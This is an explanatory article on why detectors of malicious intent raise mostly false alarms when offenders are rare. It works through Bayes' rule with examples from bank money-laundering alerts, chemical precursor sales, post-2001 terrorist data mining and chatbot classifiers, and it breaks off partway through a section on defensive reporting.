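# Inferring malicious intent when bad actors are rare: lessons from banks and precursor sellers for chatbot classifiers

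## Why do accurate detectors raise mostly false alarms when offenders are rare?

Inferring malicious intent means judging from a person's behaviour whether they plan to do harm. Banks try to do this when they search customers' transactions for money laundering, the passing of criminal income through accounts to make it look legitimate. Sellers of chemicals and synthetic DNA try to do it when they vet orders for the rare buyer who wants to make a bomb or a pathogen. More recently, AI companies have begun running classifiers (models that sort texts into categories) on what people type to chatbots. Based on the results, they refuse requests, ban accounts and in some cases report users to the police.

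Nearly everyone monitored in these trades is innocent, and this largely determines how often a suspicion is right. If offenders are rare enough, a detector can catch nine in ten of them, wrongly flag only one innocent person in a hundred, and still be wrong about more than 99% of the people it flags. Psychologists worked this out for personality tests in the 1950s. Computer scientists encountered the same problem when they built systems to detect hackers, and after 2001 it was central to a dispute over searching databases for terrorists.

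### The terms, and one example

A hypothetical bank has 1,000,000 customers, 100 of whom launder money. Its detector flags 90% of the launderers and 1% of everybody else. The next section gives banks' real figures.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all cases that are truly malicious, before anyone considers any evidence | 100 of 1,000,000, or 0.01% |
| Sensitivity (also recall) | Share of malicious cases that the detector flags | 90 of 100, or 90% |
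| False-positive rate | Share of innocent cases that the detector flags | 9,999 of 999,900, or 1% |
| Flag rate | Share of all cases, innocent or not, that the detector flags | 10,089 of 1,000,000, or about 1.01% |
| Precision | Share of flagged cases that are truly malicious | 90 of 10,089, or about 0.9% |
| Likelihood ratio | How many times more often the signal appears among malicious cases than among innocent ones | 90% ÷ 1% = 90 |

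Each flag becomes an alert that a person or program must review. Of the 10,089 alerts at this bank, 90 concern launderers and 9,999 concern honest customers, so reviewers will check about 112 alerts for every launderer they find. The detector fails to flag another ten launderers.

Sensitivity and precision are easy to confuse because both relate being a launderer to being flagged. The detector flags 90% of launderers (its sensitivity), but only 0.9% of those it flags are launderers (its precision). In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) criticized their fellow clinical psychologists over base rates. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, Meehl and Rosen had noticed colleagues treating the chance that a patient with a disorder shows a sign as if it were the chance that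 a patient with the sign has the disorder.

Doctors make the same mistake. *Evidential Impact of Base Rates* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) describes a question that researchers put to 60 physicians and students at Harvard Medical School. They were asked how likely a patient who tests positive is to have a disease, if the disease affects one person in 1,000 and the test has a false-positive rate of 5%. Almost half answered 95%. If the test catches every true case, the right answer is 2%, which 11 of the 60 gave. More recently, *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* (2026) found that many surgeons neglected base rates, to varying degrees, when they answered questions about clinical scenarios.

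Accuracy, the share of all cases that a detector classifies correctly, also misleads. The bank's detector classifies about 99.0% of customers correctly, but a detector that never flagged anyone would classify 99.99% correctly. Meehl and Rosen based their standard on this comparison. They held that a test is worth using only if it allows more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. They added that this couldn't be checked for most published tests because base rates were "virtually never reported". Vrieze's 2016 lecture slides, *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem*, give an example from a scale of the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. When 45% of the people tested had the condition, one cut-off on the scale classified 82% of them correctly, compared with 55% for assuming that nobody had it. When 16% had it, the same cut-off classified 74% correctly, compared with 84% for assuming that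 nobody had it.

That standard is too harsh for a bank, though, because it treats a missed launderer and a wasted hour of review as equally bad, which almost no one believes. Launderers are 89 times as common in the flagged group as among customers at large, so the detector narrows the search a great deal, even though any single flagged customer is probably not a launderer.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the general formula for turning "how often do offenders show this signal?" into "how often does this signal mean an offender?" Write *b* for the base rate, *s* for sensitivity and *f* for the false-positive rate. A case can end up flagged by two routes. Either it is malicious and the detector catches it, which happens in a share *bs* of all cases, or it is innocent and the detector flags it anyway, which happens in a share (1 − *b*)*f*. Precision is the first route as a fraction of both:

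$$\text{precision} = \frac{bs}{bs + (1-b)f}$$

For the bank, the first route contributes 0.0001 × 0.9 = 0.00009 and the second contributes 0.9999 × 0.01 = 0.009999, which is about 111 times as large.

The formula also shows that engineers can improve precision more by reducing false positives than by raising sensitivity. Raising sensitivity from 90% to 100% increases precision from 0.89% to only 0.99%, a change too small for a reviewer to notice. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% increases it to about 8%. For half of all flags to be right, true and false alarms must be equal in number, so *f* has to fall to 0.00009 ÷ 0.9999, or roughly 0.009%. At that rate, the detector would wrongly flag about one honest customer in 11,000, compared with one in 100 for the original detector.

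Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this calculation to a small computer network that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. With a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, only 66% of alarms would be genuine even if the detector caught every intrusion record, and 58% if it caught a more realistic 70%. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits such a system far more than the ability to recognise attacks. Several of the published detectors that the article compared with this requirement had false-positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high, though a few came close.

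Axelsson cites research on operators in power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most would have lost all faith in a device well before half its alarms were false. Low precision then lowers sensitivity too, because reviewers who have come to expect false alarms dismiss real cases. Axelsson found no such experiments in computer security, so the 50% mark is a rough guide.

By contrast, the customers the detector doesn't flag are nearly all honest. Of the 989,911 customers the bank's detector doesn't flag, ten are launderers, or about one in 99,000. But only one customer in 10,000 was a launderer to begin with, so "99.999% of the customers we cleared are honest" is much less impressive than it looks, because 99.99% of all customers were honest before anyone ran the detector.

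### Odds, and the value of a second signal

The same rule is easier to use in the form of odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false:

$$\text{odds after the signal} = \text{odds before the signal} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

Before any evidence, the odds that a given customer launders money are 100 to 999,900, or 1 to 9,999. The detector's likelihood ratio is 90. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives 90 to 9,999, or about 1 to 111, which is the same 0.9% probability as before.

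The chance that a positive result is correct depends on both the detector and the population. Vrieze applies the same test, with a likelihood ratio of 8.75, in two clinics. A patient who tests positive has an 8% chance of having the disease in the clinic where 1% of patients have it, and a 74% chance in the clinic where 25% do. The precision a vendor reports from a trial on a sample full of offenders is therefore a poor guide to precision in other populations.

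People tend to neglect the starting odds when they have vivid evidence about an individual. In a problem that Tversky and Kahneman gave to many subjects, 15% of a city's cabs are blue and the rest are green, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says that the cab in a hit-and-run was blue. Prior odds of 15 to 85 multiplied by a likelihood ratio of 80 to 20 give odds of 12 to 17, or a 41% chance that the cab was blue. The typical answer was 80%, which is the witness's reliability. Subjects did better when the figures seemed to describe a cause. Their median answer was 60% when they were told that the companies were the same size but that green cabs had 85% of the accidents. An analyst reviewing an alert is in much the same position, and a base rate of one in 10,000 is far more lopsided than 15 to 85.

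Suppose the bank now adds a second signal, just as strong as the first and independent of it. Independent means that among honest customers, tripping the first signal doesn't make tripping the second more likely, and that the same holds among launderers. The odds rise by another factor of 90 and become 8,100 to 9,999, which raises precision to about 45%. Of the 90 flagged launderers, 81 trip the second signal, as do only about 100 of the 9,999 flagged honest customers. The bank also misses nine more launderers than it did with the first signal alone.

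Few real pairs of signals behave like this. Suppose the first signal is large cash deposits and the second is frequent ones. The honest customers flagged by the first signal disproportionately run restaurants and car washes, so they also tend to deposit cash often. Say half of these honest customers trigger the second signal, while launderers still trigger it 90% of the time. Then 81 launderers and about 5,000 honest customers remain, and precision rises only from 0.9% to 1.6%. The second signal has a likelihood ratio of 90 when tested alone on the whole customer base, but only 1.8 among customers already flagged, because it mostly repeats information from the first. Vrieze warns that independent, valid evidence is rare, and that the correlation between two tests may differ between people with the condition and people without it. A firm therefore has to test the combination itself, because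 the signals' separate scores don't show how well they work together.

### The quarrel over terrorists

Much of the American argument about data mining after the September 11, 2001 attacks depends on whether such second signals exist. Schneier (2006), in *Data Mining for Terrorists*, argued that the method suits problems such as credit-card fraud, where a false alarm leads only to a phone call, but fails on terrorist plots. Jonas and Harper (2006), in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, likewise argued that companies modeling shoppers or card fraud learn from thousands or millions of past examples, whereas terrorist attacks are few and each is different, so there is no pattern to learn. They added that a 99% accurate test would mark some 3,000,000 Americans as potential terrorists.

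Jonas and Harper's most telling example is a list that the owner of Seisint, a data company, drew up in the days after the September 11 attacks. Using marketing software and criteria that included ethnicity and religion, the owner picked out 1,200 people in the United States as the biggest threats. Five were hijackers. Jonas and Harper call this a false-positive rate above 99%, using the term, as many people do, for the share of flags that were wrong. In the terms used here, the list had a precision of 0.4%, and its false-positive rate was tiny, about 1,200 people in a population of 300 million. Since there were 19 hijackers, being on the list was about 66,000 times more common among them than among everyone else. That is an enormous likelihood ratio, yet 1,195 of the 1,200 people listed were not hijackers. Jonas and Harper point out that even this result makes the method look better than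 it was, because the hijackers and their way of working were already known when the search began.

Taipale (2007) answered these objections before the US Senate in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*. Taipale accepted the arithmetic. A 99.9% accurate classifier looking for 3,000 terrorists among 300 million people would flag 2,997 of them, along with 299,997 innocent people. But Taipale argued that this wrongly assumes a single classifier making one pass, with dire consequences for everyone it flags. Real systems start from a group in which offenders are already more common, screen it using easily obtained evidence, and gather better evidence only on those who remain. They also follow links from each confirmed offender to others, which can recover people whom an earlier stage missed. For instance, a shared frequent-flyer account is a weak signal, but it becomes a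 strong one if one of its users has used a phone number known from an earlier terrorist case. Where investigators lack patterns for attacks themselves, they can model the more common activities that lead up to them, such as identity theft and buying weapons.

If Taipale's classifier had a second stage that was equally accurate and fully independent of the first, both stages would flag about 2,994 terrorists and 300 innocent people, a precision of 91%. If the second stage relied on the same traits as the first, it would still flag most of the 299,997 innocent people the first had flagged. Taipale drew on research on model systems to support the multi-stage design, and called in the testimony for more work on real ones.

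The two sides disagreed less than it seemed. Jonas and Harper did not object to using computers to trace links outward from known suspects. They argued that this would have exposed the September 11 plot, since the hijackers shared addresses, phone numbers and a frequent-flyer account, and the government already knew of two of them. Starting from a known suspect raises the base rate. The critics denied that searching the whole population without a lead could expose such a plot, and nothing in the testimony shows a working system that had done so.

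### A ceiling that anyone can calculate

Outsiders seldom learn a detector's sensitivity or false-positive rate. They more often learn how much it flags, and that turns out to be useful. The bottom of the fraction in Bayes' rule is simply the flag rate, and sensitivity can't exceed 100%, so:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{base rate} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{flag rate}} \le \frac{\text{base rate}}{\text{flag rate}}$$

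If there are 100 launderers and the bank flags 10,089 people, at most 100 of those flags can be right, so precision cannot exceed 0.99%. The actual precision is 0.89%. Axelsson similarly argues in a footnote that any detector raising 100 false alarms and at most two real ones a day has a precision of at most about 2%.

Suppose a company reports that its system flags one conversation in 1,000, and a reader estimates that at most one in 100,000 is malicious. By that estimate, at most 1% of the flags can be correct, however good the model is. If the company claims that half of the flags are correct, it implies that at least one conversation in 2,000 is malicious, and the reader can judge whether that is plausible.

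The ceiling on precision is only as accurate as the guess about the base rate, so a cautious reader will use the highest plausible value. When the flag rate is lower than the base rate, the ceiling doesn't limit precision, but the flag rate does limit sensitivity. For example, a bank that flags 50 people when 100 are laundering money must miss at least half of them. The base rate and the flag rate must also use the same definition of "malicious". A system that flags spam, fraud and bomb-making together can't be judged by the base rate of bomb-making alone.

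### What counts as a case

Every rate above is a share of some unit, such as customers or transactions, and the choice of unit can change the answer by orders of magnitude. Suppose one customer in 10,000 is a launderer, each customer makes 50 transactions a month, and five of each launderer's 50 are dirty. Then only one transaction in 100,000 is an offence. At the same sensitivity and false-positive rate, a detector that judges single transactions would have about a tenth of the precision of one that judges customers.

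If the 1% in the example is a monthly rate, the number of people flagged over a year depends on whether the same customers are flagged each month. If the detector flags a new random 1% of honest customers every month, then after a year the bank has flagged 11% of them at least once, or about 114,000 people. Even if it has also caught every launderer, fewer than one in 1,000 of the people flagged is guilty. If the same restaurant owners set off the detector every month, the number of suspects stays near 10,000, and the bank reviews each of those owners twelve times. The monthly statistics would look the same in both cases.

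The base rate depends on what counts as one event, which Axelsson calls the unit of analysis problem. Axelsson assumes that ten log records make up one event. The network Axelsson considers has two intrusions every day, so if the unit were a day, the base rate would be 100%. An alarm meaning "there is an attack today" would then always be right, but it wouldn't help the security officer.

For chatbots, the natural units are the message, the conversation and the user. A malicious user might have 100 conversations, only one of them about the crime. If ordinary users have just as many, a base rate of one malicious user in 10,000 becomes one malicious conversation in a million. Anyone who compares the flag rate per conversation with the base rate per user will therefore overestimate the maximum share of flags that can be correct by a factor of 100.

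### Acts and intentions

Intent is harder to establish than an act. An intrusion leaves traces in the logs, and an expert who studies them can usually tell whether it took place. Intent can only be inferred from acts, and other people perform the same acts for other reasons. The example so far has left out this difficulty by treating "launderer" as a fact that better measurement would reveal.

The share of innocent people who do the same thing as offenders limits what any detector can achieve by watching the act alone. Suppose a chemical seller has 1,000,000 customers, 100 of whom plan to build a bomb. All 100 order a certain precursor, a legally sold material from which something dangerous or illegal can be made. So do 2% of the other customers, who use it for farms, laboratories or swimming pools. A detector that recognises these orders without error will flag the 100 would-be bombers and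 19,998 other people, for a precision of 0.5%. Improving its recognition of orders can't help, because it already identifies every order correctly. Its likelihood ratio is 50, which is one divided by the share of innocent customers who place the order. Raising that ratio requires evidence about purpose, such as an odd quantity, a telling combination of goods or a story that doesn't hold up.

A question to a chatbot about how a poison acts on the body may come from a nursing student, a crime novelist, a frightened parent or a poisoner. A content classifier judges whether a text contains harmful material, whoever asked for it, and could in principle be right nearly every time. An intent classifier judges whether the user means to do harm, which it can't determine from the question alone when all four people type the same words.

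American law has a version of this test. In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the Supreme Court approved an officer's brief questioning and frisking of men he had watched pass a shop window again and again. Jonas and Harper interpret the stop as reasonable because the behaviour matched the planning of a robbery and didn't match any common kind of lawful behaviour. The second condition requires a low false-positive rate, and most purchases, transfers and questions fail it.

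Intentions are also hard to confirm afterwards. A would-be bomber may lose interest, and an innocent buyer can rarely prove that they had no plan. Investigating a flag often leaves a firm more or less suspicious but without a verdict, and the firm learns almost nothing about the people it never flagged. Precision then depends on whom the firm counts as guilty, and the firm can only estimate sensitivity and the base rate. Axelsson had to assume the number of intrusions even for a small computer network, and banks have to make the same kind of guess about their customers.

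## How often are banks' money-laundering alerts right?

At large American banks, roughly one alert in 600 leads to a report that law enforcement then follows up, according to a 2017 industry survey. This is only a rough proxy for precision, because investigators may follow up reports about innocent customers and ignore reports about launderers.

### From transaction to investigator

*The Future of Transaction Monitoring* (Redhead, 2021) drew on 63 interviews with compliance staff, regulators, police and others, and found that most banks monitor their customers in much the same way. Software checks transactions against rules that describe suspicious patterns, such as a burst of activity in a dormant account, money that ends up back where it started, or payments to a country the bank considers risky. It usually runs these checks in daily, weekly or monthly batches, after the money has moved.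 Banks often set different thresholds for different groups of customers, and some systems also compare customers' activity with their past activity or with that of similar customers. The rules come partly from what Redhead calls "industry lore" about how criminals behave.

When a transaction fits a rule, the software raises an alert, which up to three teams may review in turn at a large bank. If they still find the transaction suspicious, the bank files a confidential suspicious activity report (SAR) with the national financial intelligence unit (FIU), a government office that collects these reports and shares them with investigators. Many countries call a SAR a suspicious transaction report. The American FIU is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury.

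| Stage | Evidence added | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring software | Size, timing and destination of payments, set against rules or past behaviour | No alert, or an alert |
| First review | A person's quick reading of the alert, to remove obvious mistakes | Close, or pass on |
| Case analysis | The bank's file on the customer, the internet, sometimes questions to the customer or another bank | Close, or pass on |
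| Full investigation | More databases inside and outside the bank, and better tools for searching them | Close, re-examine the customer, or recommend a SAR |
| Financial intelligence unit | Reports from other firms and intelligence from abroad | Keep on file, or send to investigators |
| Investigator | Police powers, and sources closed to banks | Drop, or build a criminal case |

In principle, this is the multi-stage design that Taipale recommended to the US Senate, but the stages mostly draw on the same bank's records. The customer file can explain a lot. Heavy cash deposits, for example, are less suspicious if the customer runs a car wash. But the file can't show whether the car wash is a front. Part of a scheme may also run through another bank, and privacy law makes it very hard for banks to pool their data. Redhead attributes much of the waste to these limits. Banks know their customers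 reasonably well, but they don't know what laundering looks like in transaction data, and each bank sees only part of that data.

Redhead's interviewees estimated that 50% to 60% of the alerts raised by staff who deal with customers end in a report, compared with 2% to 10% of those raised by software. Staff usually do a sanity check before raising an alert, and several police officers and regulators thought the resulting reports contained more useful detail. The percentages are estimates from memory, and staff can only notice the customers they deal with.

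Banks confusingly use "false positive rate" to mean the share of alerts that analysts dismiss, which Redhead puts at 70% to 95%. That figure assumes the analysts are right. The standard false-positive rate, which is the share of innocent transactions that get flagged, is much smaller. Redhead reports that fewer than 0.005% of monitored transactions end in a report. Since 2% to 10% of alerts end in a report, this implies that the software flags at most one transaction in 400.

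The share of alerts that end in a report also depends heavily on the kind of banking. In EY's (2018) survey of compliance leaders, the share was 14% in retail banking, 1% in wealth management and 0.2% in capital markets. A bank that does all three could therefore quote very different "conversion rates" depending on which business it counts.

### Sixteen million alerts

The most cited figures come from the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of 19 of the institute's members, all with about $50 billion or more in assets. In 2017 these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 SARs, or one for every 25 alerts. Some of the banks keep track of inquiries from law enforcement, and at those banks a median of 4% of SARs led to one. Multiplying the two rates gives

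$$\frac{640{,}000}{16{,}000{,}000} \times 0.04 = 0.0016$$

or one alert in 625.

Every figure in that calculation is uncertain. The 4% is a median, so it counts small and large filers equally, and it leaves out banks that don't record inquiries. One SAR can also cover several alerts. If each SAR covered three alerts on average, 12% of alerts would have contributed to a SAR, and about one in 200 to a SAR that somebody followed up.

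The bank also learns of a follow-up only if the investigator contacts it. Investigators can read a SAR in the government's database without contacting the bank, so the 4% probably understates how much they use these reports. It could be too high or too low as an estimate of how many reported customers are guilty, because some inquiries clear the customer and some launderers' SARs are never read.

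The institute represents the banks that pay for this system. The 19 banks in the survey employed over 14,000 people on it and spent about $2.4 billion, so they had a reason to present it as wasteful. But the survey's ratio of SARs to alerts falls within the range that Redhead's interviewees gave independently. The banks also filed SARs on few of the approximately 2.36 million customers they had classed as "high risk". The median was roughly 6% of those customers, and law enforcement followed up on 0.3%.

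The survey's most extreme figure is for sanctions screening, in which banks compare the names on payments and accounts with a government list of people and companies they may not serve. The median rate of true matches was 0.00004%, or one in 2.5 million, and some banks found no true matches among their customers. The wording suggests that this is a share of everything screened rather than of alerts, which would make it closer to a base rate than to a precision. Sanctions screening is also the easy case, because the bank knows exactly whom it is looking for and can usually determine whether a match is real.

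### What the authorities do with the reports

European figures on the use of reports are also low, but each country counts something different. Europol, the EU's police agency, found in a 2017 survey cited by Redhead that about 10% of the reports reaching EU financial intelligence units were likely to have immediate value to an investigation. Most of the rest went into storage for possible later use. Former senior police officers whom Redhead interviewed for an earlier study guessed 1% to 2%.

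Dutch law sets a lower threshold for reporting. Firms must report "unusual" transactions, and the FIU then decides which are suspicious. FIU-the Netherlands' *2025 Annual review* (2026) counts over 3 million unusual transactions and 92,043 that the unit declared suspicious, about 3%. The unit warns against reading much into such totals. One bank may report a fraud as a single item, while another reports it as a hundred, and 51% of the transactions had no direct link to the Netherlands at either end.

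The Dutch data also allow a rare comparison between reports based on suspicion and reports triggered by a fixed rule. About 60% of the reports came from fixed thresholds, such as any credit-card payment above €15,000. In the other 40%, a firm suspected something and explained why. These reports supplied about 87% of the transactions the unit declared suspicious. By that count, a report based on suspicion was about ten times as likely to pass this stage as one based on a threshold. The comparison is rough, since the unit may act on a report in a later year than it arrived, and an explanation makes a report easier to act on even if the suspicion is wrong. Still, the difference suggests that human judgment helps identify suspicious transactions.

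Reports to Germany's financial intelligence unit (FIU) rose to 374,693 in 2025, according to *Reports of suspicion surge by 40% in Germany* (Boffa, 2026). But the number of analyses the unit sent to other authorities fell by about 24%, to 67,024, according to PayTechLaw's commentary *FIU Annual Report 2025*. The unit attributed the fall to a sharper focus on high-risk cases. These totals can't be used to calculate the share of reports used, because one analysis can combine several reports, as FIU Germany's *Jahresbericht 2024* notes.

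Germany has unusually informative data on outcomes because its prosecutors do send replies. Of 41,743 replies in 2025, 1,669 (4%) concerned a judgment, penalty order, other court decision or indictment. Prosecutors had discontinued nearly all the other cases. The FIU objects that a discontinued laundering case isn't necessarily a failure, because police often use the same intelligence to investigate the crime that produced the money. PayTechLaw counters that the FIU gives no solid data on how often that happens. Both points seem fair, so 4% is a minimum for how often the alerts were right, and the true figure is unknown.

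UK firms filed 866,616 SARs in 2024–25, about 85% of them from banks, according to the Insolvency Practitioners Association's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026). The Home Office's *Economic Crime Plan 2* (2025) describes how government analysts worked back from outcomes, searching a database of asset seizures in which investigators can tick a box if a SAR helped. In the year ending 2023, SARs helped to freeze or seize £230.4 million, 36% of the total value, and assisted with at least 73 convictions.

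The Home Office treats these figures as lower bounds. Officials strip identifying details from the intelligence before passing it on, so an investigator may not know that it came from a SAR. Others forget by the time they seize anything, or aren't sure how much a SAR must help to count. The 36% is the share of successes that involved a SAR, which can't be converted into the share of SARs that led to success. One SAR may also serve several purposes. The National Crime Agency, which houses the British FIU, gives the example of a report that informs the tax authority about unpaid tax and the local police about a theft.

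### Leads or a library?

American investigators mostly use the reports for reference. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* counts 4.8 million SARs, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, and 63.9 million searches of the database that holds them. All but about 2.5 million of these searches came from federal agencies that have built the data into their own systems, so a search may not involve an investigator typing in a name.

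The most detailed figures come from the criminal investigators of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, who also handle drug money, cybercrime and other fraud. Of the investigations they opened in fiscal 2025, 11.7% began with a filing from a bank or another business, and 88.6% had at least one such filing on their main subject.

Anthony (2026) criticized these results in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, a commentary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Anthony argued that a system which produces so few leads has failed, since it is justified as a way to find crime that would otherwise go unnoticed. According to the commentary, 11.7% of IRS investigations began with SARs and 9.2% with currency transaction reports, which banks must file when a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day.

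That misreads the source. FinCEN's 11.7% is the share of investigations started by any kind of filing, and the other figures are shares of that 11.7%, as the IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026) also shows. SARs started 89.3% of these cases, or about 10.4% of all investigations, and currency reports started 9.2%, or about 1.1% of all investigations.

The headline also mixes SARs with other filings. Anthony estimated from earlier years that the IRS opened 2,631 investigations. Taking 11.7% of those gives about 308 cases that began with a filing of any kind. The headline's 275 counts only the cases that began with a SAR, but Anthony compares it with all 28.7 million filings, 21.5 million of which were currency reports. Comparing each count with the matching filings gives one investigation per 93,000 filings of any kind, or one per 17,500 SARs.

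The correction barely weakens the argument. A more serious problem is that the 275 cases all come from one agency, the IRS, while 464 agencies can search the database. FinCEN doesn't disclose how many investigations the reports started at the FBI or anywhere else, an omission that Anthony rightly criticizes. A case can also draw on many reports. In 37 successful prosecutions that agencies nominated for a FinCEN award, investigators had reviewed 16,172 reports, or about 437 per case, though these were not typical cases. But even if all agencies together opened a hundred times as many SAR-led cases as the IRS did, that would be only one case for every 175 SARs. Anthony is very probably right that few reports work as leads.

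FinCEN and its critics are also quoting different conditional probabilities. The 88.6% is the share of investigated people who have a filing, and Anthony's ratio is the share of filings that start an investigation, so both can be correct. The first resembles sensitivity, but only among suspects the IRS had already found, so it doesn't measure how often banks report launderers whom nobody is investigating.

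It is also hard to know whether 88.6% is high. Two-thirds of the IRS's subjects had a currency report, but a busy shop can accumulate those without arousing suspicion. We would need to know how many comparable business owners who are *not* under investigation also have filings to calculate a likelihood ratio, and FinCEN doesn't give that figure. Some filings may even come after the trouble they seem to predict. *Testimony of Greg Baer*, given to the US Senate on behalf of the banking industry, includes the example of a SAR that begins when a bank sees bad press about an existing customer.

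Investigators nonetheless say that the reports help them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, ran a representative survey of staff at six federal agencies for *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020). More than 72% had used the reports between 2015 and 2018, most often to identify new subjects or expand an existing investigation. In FinCEN's own user survey, 86% of respondents said they had used the data to open an investigation or examination, but FinCEN warns that the low response rate may limit how useful the results are. That 86% can be consistent with the IRS's 11.7%, though Anthony sees a conflict. An investigator who opened one case from a SAR and nine from other sources would be among the 86%, even though only a tenth of their cases began with a SAR.

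The Dutch figures fit the same pattern. Of the 15,068 case files that FIU-the Netherlands shared in 2025, 12,143 concerned people whom investigators already suspected. The unit says such files regularly reveal accounts or business partners that the investigating team didn't know about. Even weak evidence from the files can be useful when investigators already have a suspect. Jonas and Harper recommended much the same approach for terrorism, starting from known suspects.

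Anthony answers that an investigator who already has a suspect can get a warrant. But the investigator may not know which bank to serve it on. In that case, US agencies can ask FinCEN to send the suspect's name to thousands of financial institutions, which then check for accounts. In fiscal 2025, agencies submitted the names of 6,883 people and businesses and received 64,259 positive responses, without needing a prior SAR. However, they can use this tool only for terrorism and money laundering, and only when they already have a name. A standing collection of reports can also reveal schemes that span many banks. In a recent case, reports helped the Treasury identify about $270 million in student aid linked to suspicious activity (Appel 2026, *Bank reports help FinCEN identify $270M in possible student aid schemes*).

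If investigators mainly use suspicious activity reports (SARs) as records to search, the reports' usefulness is poor evidence that the banks' suspicions were right. Investigators also search currency reports, which involve no suspicion. They seem to prefer SARs, though. The IRS's investigators searched SARs 2.2 million times in fiscal 2025 and currency reports 1.0 million times, although firms file more than four times as many currency reports.

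Most currency reports go unread. Firms filed roughly 167 million in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, and GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that agencies opened about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's portal during that period. In 2023, the one year for which GAO could also count access through agencies' own systems, agencies opened less than 3%. The $10,000 threshold dates from 1972. GAO calculated that adjusting it for inflation, to about $72,880 in 2023, would have cut the number of reports filed each year by at least 90%. Police agencies have resisted higher thresholds because nobody can tell in advance which report will matter, and keeping more reports costs them very little. Banks pay most of the expense of the reports, and the customers named in them lose privacy.

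### Nobody sees the misses

To calculate its precision properly, a bank would need to know which of its suspects were guilty. Customers report card fraud, and a bank can check a name against a sanctions list, but money laundering is harder to confirm. One European specialist told Redhead that "launderers don't leave a calling card", and Redhead found that financial intelligence units and police forces don't usually trace what becomes of a report.

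Banks get little feedback on their reports. In Britain, firms that file suspicious activity reports (SARs) get the National Crime Agency's *SARs Reporter Booklet* (2026), a "sanitised summary" of feedback from police forces. Baer (2017) told the US House of Representatives that bank examiners may not learn of a bank's successes, and therefore concentrate on what they can count, such as alerts, SARs and compliance staff. That gives banks a reason to file more reports, regardless of their quality.

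American regulators have begun to address part of this. In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed new rules to make banks' programmes more effective and acknowledged that the existing rules set no standard for effectiveness. But the consultancy K2 Integrity says the proposal leaves out several related reforms, including more openness from law enforcement about how it uses banks' reports.

The bank knows even less about the people it cleared. Examiners review how well analysts handle alerts, and many banks run below-the-line tests, in which they temporarily lower a rule's threshold and have analysts review the transactions it would otherwise have narrowly missed. This can reveal a badly placed threshold, but it can't find laundering that doesn't fit the pattern of any rule. In both kinds of check, a second reviewer judges whether the activity looks suspicious, but nobody learns whether the customer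 was laundering money.

Investigating customers at random would in principle give an unbiased answer, but launderers are too rare for that to work well either. The hypothetical bank in the previous section missed ten launderers among the 989,911 customers it didn't flag. If it investigated a random 10,000 of those customers, and did so perfectly, it would have about a 10% chance of finding even one of the ten. If it had missed a hundred launderers instead, the same audit would still find none more than a third of the time.

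Estimates from outside the banks can't be converted into the share of a bank's customers who launder money. The most quoted one, which Redhead traces to the United Nations, is that criminals launder between 2% and 5% of the world's economic output each year. The Home Office says the British total may be hundreds of billions of pounds but is hard to estimate. Its survey found that 2% of businesses with employees had known or suspected laundering incidents in a year. A bank can measure its flag rate exactly, but it can only guess its base rate, sensitivity and true precision.

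### What machine learning can and can't improve

Banks have tried to reduce the waste with machine learning. In the most common arrangement Redhead describes, banks train a model on old alerts to distinguish those that led to a SAR from those that analysts dismissed. The model then ranks new alerts by how closely they resemble each group. Some banks let it close the lowest-ranked alerts. In a 2018 industry survey that Redhead cites, 34% of financial institutions were using new analytical techniques against money laundering, and another 35% were experimenting with them.

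Redhead found the early results from machine learning promising but mostly anecdotal and hard to verify. The head of monitoring at one European institution said that regular retuning, which isn't specific to machine learning, had helped to raise the share of alerts ending in a report above 30%, several times the usual rate. Redhead's interviews date from 2020, so they can't show how well current models perform. The authorities are now adopting similar tools to cope with the volume of reports. MROS, the Swiss FIU, has complained that the reports it receives have become less substantive, and in 2025 it was testing a system that scores them for priority.

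A model of this kind learns from analysts' decisions, because no one has a large set of confirmed launderers to train it on. A good one predicts what an analyst would have decided, which can save a lot of labour. One specialist estimated that handling an alert accounts for over 90% of its cost. But the model will also tend to repeat the analysts' blind spots, and the usual statistics won't reveal them.

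The conversion rate is an especially poor guide, because a bank can raise it by looking less hard. American authorities have fined banks that narrowed their thresholds to cap alerts at the number their staff could handle, and so missed activity they should have reported. A fairer trial would run the old and new systems on the same transactions and give the alerts to analysts who didn't know which system had raised them. The bank would also fully investigate a random sample of the alerts the model would have closed. Without that sample, a bank that halves its alerts can't tell whether the model has spared honest customers or let launderers through.

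## Why do banks report customers they hardly suspect?

A bank that fails to report a launderer can face fines, criminal charges and bad press, but almost nothing happens to a bank that reports an honest customer. Banks therefore have good reason to report customers their own analysts think are probably innocent. Reporting someone to avoid blame or penalties, rather than out of suspicion, is called defensive reporting. Most alerts are already false because launderers are rare, and defensive reporting lets more of these false alerts through the reviews that should remove them.

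### A visible mistake and an invisible one

In October 2024 TD Bank, one of the ten largest banks in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and agreed to pay about $3 billion. It had left roughly 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored for six years, and three criminal networks had moved more than $670 million through its accounts. Prosecutors made all this public, so any compliance officer in the country could read it.

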